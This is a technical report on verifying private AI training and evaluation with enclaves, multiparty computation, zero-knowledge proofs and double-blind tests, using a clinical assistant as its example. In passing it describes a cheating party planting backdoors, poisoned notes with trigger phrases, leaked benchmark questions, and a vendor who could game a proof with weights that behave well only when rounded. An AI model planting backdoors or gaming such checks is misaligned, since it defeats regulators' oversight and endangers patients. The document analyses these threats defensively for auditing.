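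Large models train on many machines, but the available evidence does not cover that case. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They note that the protection blocks the usual direct route between GPUs on different machines, so the data have to take a slower path through the main processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation reports on distributed training to future work, and *Atlas* (2025), a system for tracking how a model was made, lists coordinating enclaves on several machines as a possible extension.

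NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a full rack, which contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts all the connections between them. One rack would be enough for many fine-tuning jobs, but the largest training runs need many racks.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes an approach that doesn't need protected GPUs. An enclave on the main processor keeps the model, adds the noise and gives the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU. It then repeats a random selection of these calculations to check them. Repeating 1% of the steps would detect cheating more than 99% of the time if the GPU's owner had falsified 500 steps, but only 1% of the time if the owner had falsified one. The owner could also read what the GPU processes, so this approach suits a hospital that trains on its own notes better than a vendor that wants to hide its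 weights.

Fine-tuning the clinical assistant doesn't have to wait for multi-machine enclaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a model of a plausible size in an afternoon on one GPU.

### Whom the hospitals still have to trust

Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a signing key can produce a valid report for any program, without having the chip. The hospitals' key service would then release the decryption keys to a machine that isn't an enclave. Allen and colleagues add that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker and a spy agency from doing this together. They might not be able to read what an existing enclave is processing, but they could add a fake enclave to a network, possibly without anyone noticing.

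The hospitals also have to trust whoever houses the machine. Researchers have demonstrated physical and side-channel attacks on enclaves. Allen and colleagues explain that current server enclaves give up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, so the cloud company has to control access to the building. This is a good reason to have a cloud company house the machine. The vendor might want the notes and a hospital might want the weights, but a cloud company has less to gain from either.

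RAND's guide is favourable to enclaves and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that they are "tamper-proof against physical access". That claim is hard to reconcile with what Allen and colleagues describe. They still consider enclaves the only workable option today for large computations on private data, because the cryptographic alternatives are several orders of magnitude slower.

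Gloria Z examines whether enclaves could help enforce an international agreement on AI and finds current ones "unacceptably vulnerable" for that purpose. An inspected state would have physical access to its machines and perhaps influence over a chip maker. It could also run an unreported virtual machine next to the attested ones. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1% of its capacity, the hidden part could perform about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, enough to reach a threshold in one proposed treaty.

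Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic, because companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves and have a commercial reason to fix many of the flaws. Open chip designs would let outsiders check more of the hardware. The chip maker's control of the keys is the hardest problem and has no settled solution, although requiring signatures from several parties would spread the trust among them.

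These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different opponents. A software vendor probably couldn't persuade Intel or NVIDIA to certify a false key, so a regulator can reasonably give an attested training run much more weight than the vendor's word. A government might be able to force a chip maker on its own territory to certify one, so another government would have little reason to accept reports that rely on that chip maker's keys.

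## Secure multiparty training: when nobody sees the data in the clear

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) removes the need to trust a chip maker, because nobody can read the inputs unless enough of the parties combine their shares of the data. Training this way is far slower than training in an enclave, and it hides the training from anyone who wants to check it for safety.

### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

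Most of these systems use *secret sharing*. To enter a number, a hospital picks random shares that add up to it and gives one to each party. As in secure aggregation, totals wrap around at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000, hospital A enters a 6 and hospital B enters a 7:

| | Share at A | Share at B | Share at C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 351 | 782 | 873 | 2,006, so 6 |
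| B's number | 640 | 98 | 269 | 1,007, so 7 |
| Sum | 991 | 880 | 142 | 2,013, so 13 |

Even if B and C compare their shares of A's number, they lack the third share, so every value from 0 to 999 remains possible. To add the two numbers, each hospital adds the shares it already holds, without sending anything. The results are shares of the total, 13. Unlike in secure aggregation, nobody learns the total, and the hospitals can keep computing with its shares.

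Multiplication is harder because the product contains terms such as 351 × 98, which mix shares from different hospitals. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*: three numbers a, b and c = a · b that nobody knows and that the hospitals hold in shares. Suppose they are 21, 43 and 903. To multiply x = 6 by y = 7, the hospitals subtract their shares of a from their shares of x and announce the results, which add up to d = x − a = −15. In the same way they get e = y − b = −36. Then

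x · y = c + d · b + e · a + d · e = 903 − 645 − 756 + 540 = 42

Because a and b are random, d and e reveal nothing about x and y. Each hospital can compute its share of the product from its shares of a, b and c, so the product, 42, stays hidden too. Every multiplication uses up one triple. The triples come either from an outside dealer, who must not collude with anyone, or from a slower protocol the parties run beforehand.

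### Why neural networks are expensive in this form

A neural network mostly adds and multiplies fractions, but the shares are whole numbers. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies every value by 2¹⁶ and rounds it, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. The product of two such values is too large by a factor of 2¹⁶ and has to be scaled down, which each party can do to its own share without sending a message. Occasionally, the shares wrap around in a way that makes the result wrong by about 2³². The chance of this is tiny, roughly x · 2⁻³¹ for a product of size x, but a training step scales down millions of products.

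Comparisons are worse because no hospital can tell from its share whether a number is negative. The parties have to convert the number into shares of its individual bits and run a logical circuit on them, which takes several exchanges of messages. Networks also use exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the parties have to approximate with multiplications and comparisons. When Xie and colleagues measured a training step built from standard operations, multiplying matrices caused 9% of the traffic, and these other functions caused nearly all the rest.

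The parties can handle many independent multiplications in one exchange, but each layer needs the result of the layer before. They therefore have to exchange messages for every layer, first to compute the answer and then the gradients. Even after Xie and colleagues had optimised the training step, one step on 32 short film reviews took 1,208 rounds of messages and 22.6 gigabytes per party, not counting the final weight update.

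### Parties that follow the protocol and parties that cheat

The most efficient protocols assume that every party follows the rules, though a party may study everything it receives. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) showed in simulations that a party that breaks the rules of such a protocol can plant backdoors or expose training data, often with little loss of accuracy to reveal the attack. Less efficient protocols add redundant information to the shares so that the honest parties notice tampering and stop.

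*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on three machines. The fast network in the table carried 12 gigabits per second with a 0.5-millisecond round-trip delay, and the slow one carried 2 gigabits per second with an 80-millisecond delay.

| Model | Weights | Fast network, all follow the rules | Fast network, one may cheat | Slow network, all follow the rules | Slow network, one may cheat |
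|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income predictor | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 5.9 hours | 2.1 days |
| Digit recogniser | 431,000 | 2 hours | 14.6 hours | 4.3 days | 6.1 weeks |
| Image classifier | 3.9 million | 15.2 hours | 5.3 days | 4.6 weeks | 48.6 weeks |
| BERT (fine-tuning) | 85 million | 5.4 days | 4.2 weeks | 17.3 weeks | No estimate |

Many of these times are extrapolated from a few training steps. Protection against cheating made training about five to eleven times slower, while the slow network made it take between 22 and 200 times as long. That network had a sixth of the bandwidth but 160 times the delay, so the parties must have spent most of the training time waiting for messages. Three hospitals in different cities would have the same problem.

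These figures also depend on at least two of the three machines being honest. In the protocols behind them, each machine holds two of the three shares of every number, so two colluding hospitals could read the third one's notes. Some protocols can withstand two dishonest machines out of three, but they are even slower.

### The largest models so far

The largest published runs appear to be on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights that classifies text rather than writing it. *SecP-Tuning*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that one step of training all its weights on 512-token texts took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic on a 3-gigabit-per-second local network.

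Xie and colleagues reduced the work by treating the original weights as public and hiding only a small LoRA adapter, which has about 131,000 weights, judging by its dimensions. On the same kind of network, two parties trained it to tell positive from negative film reviews in 2.5 hours, with 3.9 terabytes of traffic each. The training set had only 32 reviews, averaging 17 tokens. The trained model was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training. Over a 200-megabit-per-second connection with a 40-millisecond delay, the run took 27.7 hours. These times exclude the time a trusted dealer needs to prepare the triples, and the protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules.

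Xie and colleagues call theirs the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with all the gradient calculations in MPC. That is debatable, since Lycklama and colleagues had already timed part of such a run with BERT. Either way, the protocol is far from able to train the clinical assistant. The film review run processed about 82,000 tokens. At that speed, a hospital's fine-tuning job of 300 million tokens would take roughly a year with RoBERTa-large, and a base model with eight billion weights is more than twenty times as large. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed only an afternoon for a model of that size in an enclave.

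Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate on encrypted numbers, without the messages that parties exchange in multiparty computation, but it is no closer to making training practical. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) reports that training a small digit recogniser on 4,800 images took 49 minutes.

### A correct computation on whatever the parties entered

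Even if MPC were fast, it would guarantee only that the computation ran correctly on whatever the parties entered, including any planted notes. Enclaves have the same limit. *FuSeFL* hides both the model and the data from the participants, but explicitly excludes such poisoned data from its scope.

Once the parties release the finished weights to the vendor, the vendor can test the model as usual, but nobody can supervise training in the usual way. An engineer normally watches the error fall, reads a few of the model's answers and looks up the records that produced a strange result. In MPC, the parties would have to agree to reveal each of these values, and doing so can leak information about the private data.

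Xie and colleagues measured how closely a data owner could copy the vendor's adapter under three earlier protocols that show the data owner some intermediate results. In one of them, the data owner sees the model's internal activations on its own examples. A single batch of 32 film reviews was enough to build a copy that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Other protocols, including *SecP-Tuning*, reveal only the model's scores for each possible answer, and copies built from these scores agreed with the original on about 94%. A model that the data owner trained alone already agreed on up to 92.2% in the three easier tasks, so the 94% figure is less alarming than it looks. On the hardest task, though, copying beat training alone by at least ten percentage points under every protocol.

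A vendor therefore has good reason to refuse to let a hospital watch the activations. Some designs avoid this conflict by giving up the vendor's secrecy. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the base model is public, and the data owner keeps the adapter and does the steps that work poorly under encryption.

If nobody may look, the parties have to write every check into the computation before it starts. Xie and colleagues did this for the rounding failures described above. A failure produces gradient entries of around ten million, while normal entries are around one or smaller. The program compares every entry with 10 and computes a hidden bit o, which is 1 if all entries are below the limit and 0 otherwise. It then updates each weight w, for which training proposes the new value w′, as follows:

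w ← w + o · (w′ − w)

If o is 0, the weight stays the same. The parties send the same messages in both cases, so neither learns whether the program skipped the step. The program skipped about 10% of the steps on the film reviews and half of them on longer restaurant and shop reviews. Without the check, accuracy on one task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, which is close to the accuracy of guessing.

This worked because the researchers knew exactly what a failure would look like. The hospitals could write similar checks for other faults they can describe in advance, such as a dose outside a plausible range, but not for an unknown trigger phrase.

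### Testing hidden data before training

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to run statistical tests on data that stay hidden. Each hospital loads its records in committed form before the hospitals reveal which tests they want, so none of them can adjust its data to pass. A hospital that pretends its network has failed and asks to start again still has to use the same records.

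The tests cover ranges, averages, variances and whole distributions. Suppose the hospitals agree that 20% of the patients should be children, and hospital B's 1,000 records include 260. The χ² test adds up the squared deviations from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (260 − 200)² / 200 + (740 − 800)² / 800 = 22.5

With two groups, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so B's data fail. The other hospitals learn that B failed but not how many children it treated.

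HOLMES is fast because it does little of this work in MPC. Each hospital calculates statistics on its own records and sends every other hospital a zero-knowledge proof that they are correct. The joint computation only combines statistics from several hospitals. A further check confirms that each hospital used the same records for the proofs and the training. For two banks with 41,188 customer records each, a full set of tests took 29 seconds. With two to ten banks, HOLMES was 77 to 264 times faster than doing everything in MPC. It stays secure even if all parties but one cheat.

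The tests are much better at finding unsuitable data than at finding sabotage. In a simulation where Chang and colleagues altered values by the smallest possible step, the χ² test detected the changes only after they reached about 5% of the values, and tests of the average only after about 10%. A few dozen planted notes among 100,000 would pass easily. The tests also require columns of numbers or categories, so the hospitals would first have to convert free text into one of these.

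Each test result also reveals a little about the data. A hospital that can test whether another hospital's average is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on will eventually find the average. Chang and colleagues suggest allowing only tests on an agreed list or limiting how many can be run. They leave the parties to decide which tests they need, and know of no systematic way to make that decision.

### Arc: audits long after training

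Many faults become visible only when the model is in use. *Holding Secrets Accountable*, by Lycklama and colleagues, describes Arc, a system that lets someone who received a suspicious answer have it investigated later, while the data and the model stay hidden. Such an investigation is difficult because the vendor might present a different model, or a hospital might present cleaned-up records.

Arc prevents this with a chain of commitments. Before training, each hospital commits to its notes, and the computing parties check that the shares it enters match that commitment. After training, the computing parties jointly compute a commitment to the finished model and another to the random numbers used in training. They sign the list of all these commitments, each hospital confirms that its commitment is on it, and the vendor keeps the signed list as a receipt.

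When a doctor later asks the assistant a question, the computing parties check that the vendor has entered the committed model. They extend the receipt with commitments to the question and the answer, then give it to the doctor. If the answer turns out to be dangerous, the doctor can present the receipt and request an audit. The hospitals and the vendor enter their data and model again, and the protocol compares them with the commitments. If something doesn't match or a party breaks off the audit, the protocol identifies who is responsible.

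Comparing millions of hidden numbers with a commitment would normally be very slow. Arc treats the numbers x₁ to x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point β, which the parties choose only after the commitment exists:

ρ = ω + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_dβᵈ

The hospital also commits to a random number ω, which keeps ρ from revealing anything about the data. Since β is public, the parties can compute their shares of ρ without exchanging messages. The hospital then proves that its commitment gives the same ρ. For example, with β = 2, the numbers 4, 7 and 9 give 108 before adding ω, while 4, 8 and 9 give 112. A false set of numbers can match for at most d values of β, out of an extremely large number of possible values.

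This adds about 11 minutes to the 5.4 days of fine-tuning BERT. The same checks would add 1.1 days with an ordinary hash function computed in MPC, and 16 weeks with a separate commitment for every number. The doctor's receipt is 720 bytes, whatever the size of the model. When the model answers a question, the checks take at least ten times as long as the answer itself, but that is still only seconds, or a few minutes for BERT.

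Lycklama and colleagues implemented several audits:

- A robustness audit adds small random changes to the input many times and tests whether the model's answer stays the same.
- A fairness audit does this with changes that should not matter, such as a person's sex in a credit application.
- An accountability audit estimates how much each training example, or each data holder's whole data set, contributed to the answer.
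- An explanation audit estimates which parts of the input influenced the answer most.

For the clinical assistant, the accountability audit would be the most useful. If it showed that a dangerous recommendation came mainly from hospital B's notes, staff there could search them for the cause. But Lycklama and colleagues designed these audits for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. For a model that writes free text, someone would first have to define when two answers count as the same.

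An audit also requires every hospital to keep its original notes and enter them again, which could conflict with rules on deleting patient data. It starts from an answer that someone already finds suspicious, so it can't search for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Developments since Arc

Since 2024, researchers have made the training itself faster. On the film reviews, Xie and colleagues' protocol was 26 times faster than the published figure for training all the weights in MPC, although on different hardware. However, it has no audit stage, and both it and *SecP-Tuning* assume that nobody cheats, which seems unsuitable for an audit. *SMASH*, from 2026, protects large language models against cheating parties during inference, but not during training.

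Arc's checks could probably handle larger models, since most of their computation happens outside MPC. Building a training protocol that withstands cheating at that scale is harder. Even with such a protocol, the joint signature on a receipt is convincing only to someone who believes that at least one of the computing parties was honest. A regulator who suspects that the vendor and the hospitals are all colluding would need a proof that an outsider can check.

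## Zero-knowledge proofs about a training run or its result

A regulator who trusts neither the chip maker nor any of the parties can ask for a zero-knowledge proof. Whoever holds the secret material computes the proof once, and anyone can check it later without seeing the data or the weights. The proof's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The main drawback is the computing power needed to produce it.

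### What such a proof guarantees

Suppose the vendor wants to convince the regulator of a claim about the clinical assistant. *Completeness* means that the regulator's check succeeds if the claim is true and the vendor follows the procedure. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the check fails however the vendor cheats, except with negligible probability. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for which this probability is below one in 10³⁸ if the underlying cryptography is secure.

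*Zero knowledge* means that the regulator learns nothing except that the claim is true. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition, which is that someone without the secrets could forge a record of the whole exchange that nobody could tell from a real one, so the real record can't contain useful information about the secrets. The forger can do this by choosing the regulator's random questions in advance, which a real prover can't. A hash function can supply the questions instead of the regulator, so that outsiders can check the proof without having taken part.

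*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs about training, test results and individual answers. For the clinical assistant, a *proof of training* would establish that the model's weights came from running a given algorithm on a given committed dataset, and a *proof of score* would establish that those weights reach a given score on a given set of questions. A proof of training takes far more computation because it has to cover every step of the run.

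### How a gradient step becomes equations

Like secret sharing, these proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the training program must scale and round every value. The vendor then proves that each number in the training step follows from earlier ones.

Most of a step consists of multiplying rows of numbers by columns. For example, the row (2, 4) times the column (3, 5) is 2 · 3 + 4 · 5 = 26. The *sumcheck* protocol lets the regulator verify this without redoing the multiplication. The row becomes the line A(x) = 2 + 2x, which is 2 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The column becomes B(x) = 3 + 2x. The vendor sends the product of the two lines:

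g(x) = A(x) · B(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²

The regulator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random point, say x = 7, where g(7) = 272. The vendor uses its earlier commitments to the row and the column to prove that A(7) = 16 and B(7) = 17, and 16 · 17 = 272.

To claim 27 instead, the vendor would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 11x + 4x², which gives 279 at x = 7. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, and Liang and colleagues' system picks x from about 2²⁵⁵ values. A row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 such rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left to check. The zero-knowledge version also masks the polynomials.

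Networks also use functions that are not sums or products. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For their system zkDL, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, split each input z into its size u and a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The vendor then has to satisfy three equations:

z = u · (2s − 1),  a = u · s,  g_z = g_a · s

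a is the output of ReLU, g_a is the gradient with respect to that output, and g_z is the gradient passed back to the input. If z is −7, then u is 7 and s is 0, so a and g_z are 0. Further checks must confirm that u is not negative and s is 0 or 1.

Updating a weight involves multiplying its gradient by a small step size, which amounts to a division with rounding. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) express the claim that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, as

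2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

To prove that 270 divided by 100 rounds to 3, the vendor can show that 640 = 200 · 3 + 40, where 640 is 2 · 270 + 100 and 200 is 2 · 100. A false answer of 2 would require a remainder of 240, which is outside the allowed range. Always rounding down would be simpler, but it lowered the accuracy of three image models by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

For exponentials and similar functions, the vendor proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Finally, the weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so the vendor can't secretly add a step in between.

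### zkDL, Kaizen and ZkAudit

The first practical proofs of training covered only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In 2023, zkDL could prove each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in less than a second, using batches of 64 images. It was fast because the prover commits to the values around every ReLU, so the proofs don't have to follow the order of training and the prover can prove the same operation across many layers and steps together.

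*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, which produces a proof of the whole run so far after each iteration. The proof stays at 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run. For VGG-11, an image model with 10 million weights, trained in batches of 16, the preprint reported 22 minutes of proving per iteration. Liang and colleagues, who cite the later conference version, give 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

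At 15 minutes each, 10,000 iterations take about 104 days. A language model with eight billion weights has 800 times as many weights as VGG-11.

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, added support for *softmax*, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. They say zkDL and Kaizen avoided it by using a simpler measure of error. In ZkAudit's first stage, the provider commits to the data, then uses public random numbers to set the order of the training examples, and proves every gradient step. In the second stage, someone can propose any function of the data and the weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it is correct. A regulator could use this to count the notes that contain a certain phrase.

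For a full-size MobileNet v2, another image model, proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. On photographs of skin diseases, the model reached 38.5% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after ordinary training. Checking 1,020 flower photographs for similarity to a copyright holder's picture cost an estimated $108. However, ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which the vendor might consider proprietary.

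### Proofs of training for language models

The newest systems make the problem smaller by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* covers the model's answers, the gradients and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. One step at that size takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

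In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens. Their system combines the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes for the whole run. It also commits to the source of each record and enforces quotas, so a proof could show, for instance, that no more than a fifth of the examples came from hospital C. To limit the computation needed for proving, the system replaces some functions with approximations. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by 2% to 3%.

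| System | What one step covers | Proving time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million weights, 64 images | Under 1 second | Under 3 hours |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights, 16 images | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million weights, 1 image | 48 to 328 seconds | 5 to 38 days |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA on 13 billion weights, one small batch | About 250 seconds | 29 days |
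| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA, texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | 2 to 4 days |

The systems differ in hardware, model and batch size, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. If Akgül and colleagues' figures hold for the clinical assistant, and each step covers one text of 2,048 tokens, a hospital's job of 300 million tokens would need about 146,000 steps and four to eight weeks of proving. That is slow but no longer absurd for a medical product, and several machines could share the work because the weights after every step are known once training is over. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training a large model from scratch by about 500,000.

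Existing proofs also verify a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. GPUs round floating-point numbers as they calculate, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's actual calculation, but only for randomly chosen steps. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and an independent device would record hashes of the traffic between machines. When the regulator picks a step, the developer would recompute it and prove that the calculation matches the hashes.

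They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built the system. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the model's answers, so it couldn't show whether the vendor had rewarded the assistant's written reasoning.

### Who could produce a proof of training

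Whoever produces one of these proofs normally has to hold the data, the weights and the training program at the same time, which most of the arrangements described earlier exist to prevent. On-premise fine-tuning is an exception if the hospital can read the vendor's program. The hospital could then prove to the vendor and the regulator that the tuned weights came from the notes it had committed to. In federated learning, each hospital could prove its own update. In multiparty training, the parties would have to compute the proof jointly, which would further slow an already slow method.

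The vendor's recipe is harder to protect than the notes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training do not hide the training process, because the rules for checking the proof essentially contain it. As with secret code in an enclave, one auditor could check the rules on the other parties' behalf. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the specification private, which is another reason building it would be valuable.

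### Proving a score instead of a training run

The work of proving a run grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, leaves out the run altogether and proves a score. With the vendor as trainer and the regulator as auditor, it works as follows:

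1. The regulator fixes the objective, which is the formula for the score, and the range of acceptable scores. The vendor turns this formula and the model's architecture into a fixed set of equations.
2. The vendor commits to the weights.
3. The regulator reveals the questions.
4. The vendor runs the model on them and proves the score, working backwards from the last layer to the first.

This order prevents the vendor from training the model on the questions, and the regulator from changing the scoring formula to make the model fail.

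The usual score is the *loss*, which measures how unlikely the model considers a given text:

L = −Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given all the tokens before it. Suppose the regulator supplies a request for a lethal drug combination and a three-token refusal, and the model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. A lower loss would mean that the model is more likely to produce this refusal.

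This differs from counting the requests the assistant refuses, because an assistant that refuses in different words could get a poor score. To prove that count, the vendor would also have to prove which answers the assistant writes by itself and how a grading program judges them.

Liang and colleagues list other possible objectives, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people. A very low loss on a particular text can be a sign that the model memorised it. But the vendor sees every text in the test, so a hospital could use this to check for a patient's note only by disclosing the note to the vendor.

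### What the zkLLMPoT figures cover

Liang and colleagues report that, for a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The regulator needs less than half a second to check the result. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for the largest, but the vendor does this only once per model.

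These times cover the model's main operations, not an end-to-end proof. The researchers measured operations separately on synthetic numbers, estimated some times from those measurements, and added up the results. If each question needed its own proof, 1,000 questions of this length would take about 36 hours for the largest model on one GPU. That would be acceptable for a yearly inspection but inconvenient for daily development.

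The vendor sees the questions in step 3 and could train a later version of the assistant on them, so the regulator can use each set only once. A regulator who tests every update needs new questions each time, or an enclave that hides the questions from the vendor.

The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. This copy will usually score close to the original, but a dishonest vendor might look for weights that behave well when rounded and badly otherwise. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the vendor to deploy the rounded version.

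zkLLMPoT (zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models) does not show how the vendor obtained the weights, despite its name. A vendor who had copied a competitor's model could produce the same proof. The proof also does not show that doctors are using the committed model. To show that, the vendor would have to prove that individual answers came from it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, but describes them as computationally intensive.

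### Does ZKPROV bind answers to a dataset?

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, promise something that would suit the hospitals very well: a proof that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, without the cost of proving each training step. In their main measurements with Llama 3.1 8B and a set of biomedical questions, producing the proof took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. (A comparison with other systems in the same paper lists 122 seconds.)

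An authority, such as a hospital, signs a label that contains a commitment to the dataset and a description of it. The provider fine-tunes a base model and calculates the difference ΔW between the new and old weights. It then derives a list of random-looking numbers v from its commitments to the label and the signature, and computes

B = ΔW · v

For instance, if ΔW is (2, −1, 3) and v is (5, 4, 1), then B is 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. The provider proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between two committed sets of weights, and that B is correct. It also hashes the committed label together with the question and the answer.

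None of these equations contains a gradient or a training record. A provider could obtain a signed label for hospital A's notes, train on something else, and calculate B from the resulting ΔW. Every check would succeed, because any change to the weights has a correct value of B. The construction therefore does not provide the statistical guarantee Namazi and colleagues claim, that the model could not have reached its state without the authorised data. Their formal soundness test counts a proof as forged only if it contains a signature on a label the authority never signed.

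The link to the answer is just as weak, because the hash would tie the question, answer and label together even if a person had typed the answer. The proof therefore establishes only that the provider has a validly signed label and made consistent calculations with some weights. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen and with proofs of individual answers. Those systems would have to supply the missing evidence, and they would add their usual computing overhead.

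### False data and badly chosen scores

Even a complete proof of training has the same limit as enclaves and multiparty computation, since it starts from whatever data the prover committed to. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge this for ZkAudit. A signature helps only if the signer is reliable, and ZKPROV assumes the signing authority is honest. A hospital could sign records of invented patients as easily as records of real ones. To discover this, someone would have to compare the records with evidence from outside the computation, such as appointments or laboratory results.

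The proof also does not cover the choice of score. If the regulator chooses questions that miss the assistant's fault, a proof will only make an irrelevant score more trustworthy. For example, a vendor could probably obtain a valid proof that one of Betley and colleagues' misaligned models scores well on refusals. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

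## Testing the finished model when tester and owner keep secrets from each other

A proof of score such as zkLLMPoT shows the vendor the whole test, so the regulator can use each set of questions only once. An enclave can run the same test while hiding the questions from the vendor and the weights from the tester. In 2026, Google let outside evaluators test one of its models this way.

Secrecy makes it harder to verify properties of the data or the training run than properties of the finished model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that many claims about a model's safety or capabilities are difficult to verify from how it was trained, and that testing the trained model is more useful. Such a test needs the finished weights, some questions and a way to grade the answers. It works the same way whether the weights came from a federation, a single hospital or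 an enclave, even if nobody kept the training records. The memorisation test needs both the vendor's weights and the hospitals' notes, and an enclave can run it without showing the notes to the vendor.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

An evaluator usually tests a company's model over the internet, so the company's computers receive every question in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions may slip into later training data by accident, even if the company has promised not to store them. It cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

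The nonprofit OpenMined rehearsed a solution in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The old language model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public, stood in for the secrets. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including only 71 seconds to move the files and compute the result.

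In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had held these questions in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wrote its own questions to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

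Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the *inference code*, the program that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine with a GPU enclave and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both parties request an attestation report and check which software the enclave is running.
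4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their secret files and their code. They may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reads what is visible of the other's code and gets confirmation that the blacked-out parts call only approved functions. Then it approves the computation or refuses.
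7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance.

In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Google did not see the questions or the answers, and neither evaluator saw the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

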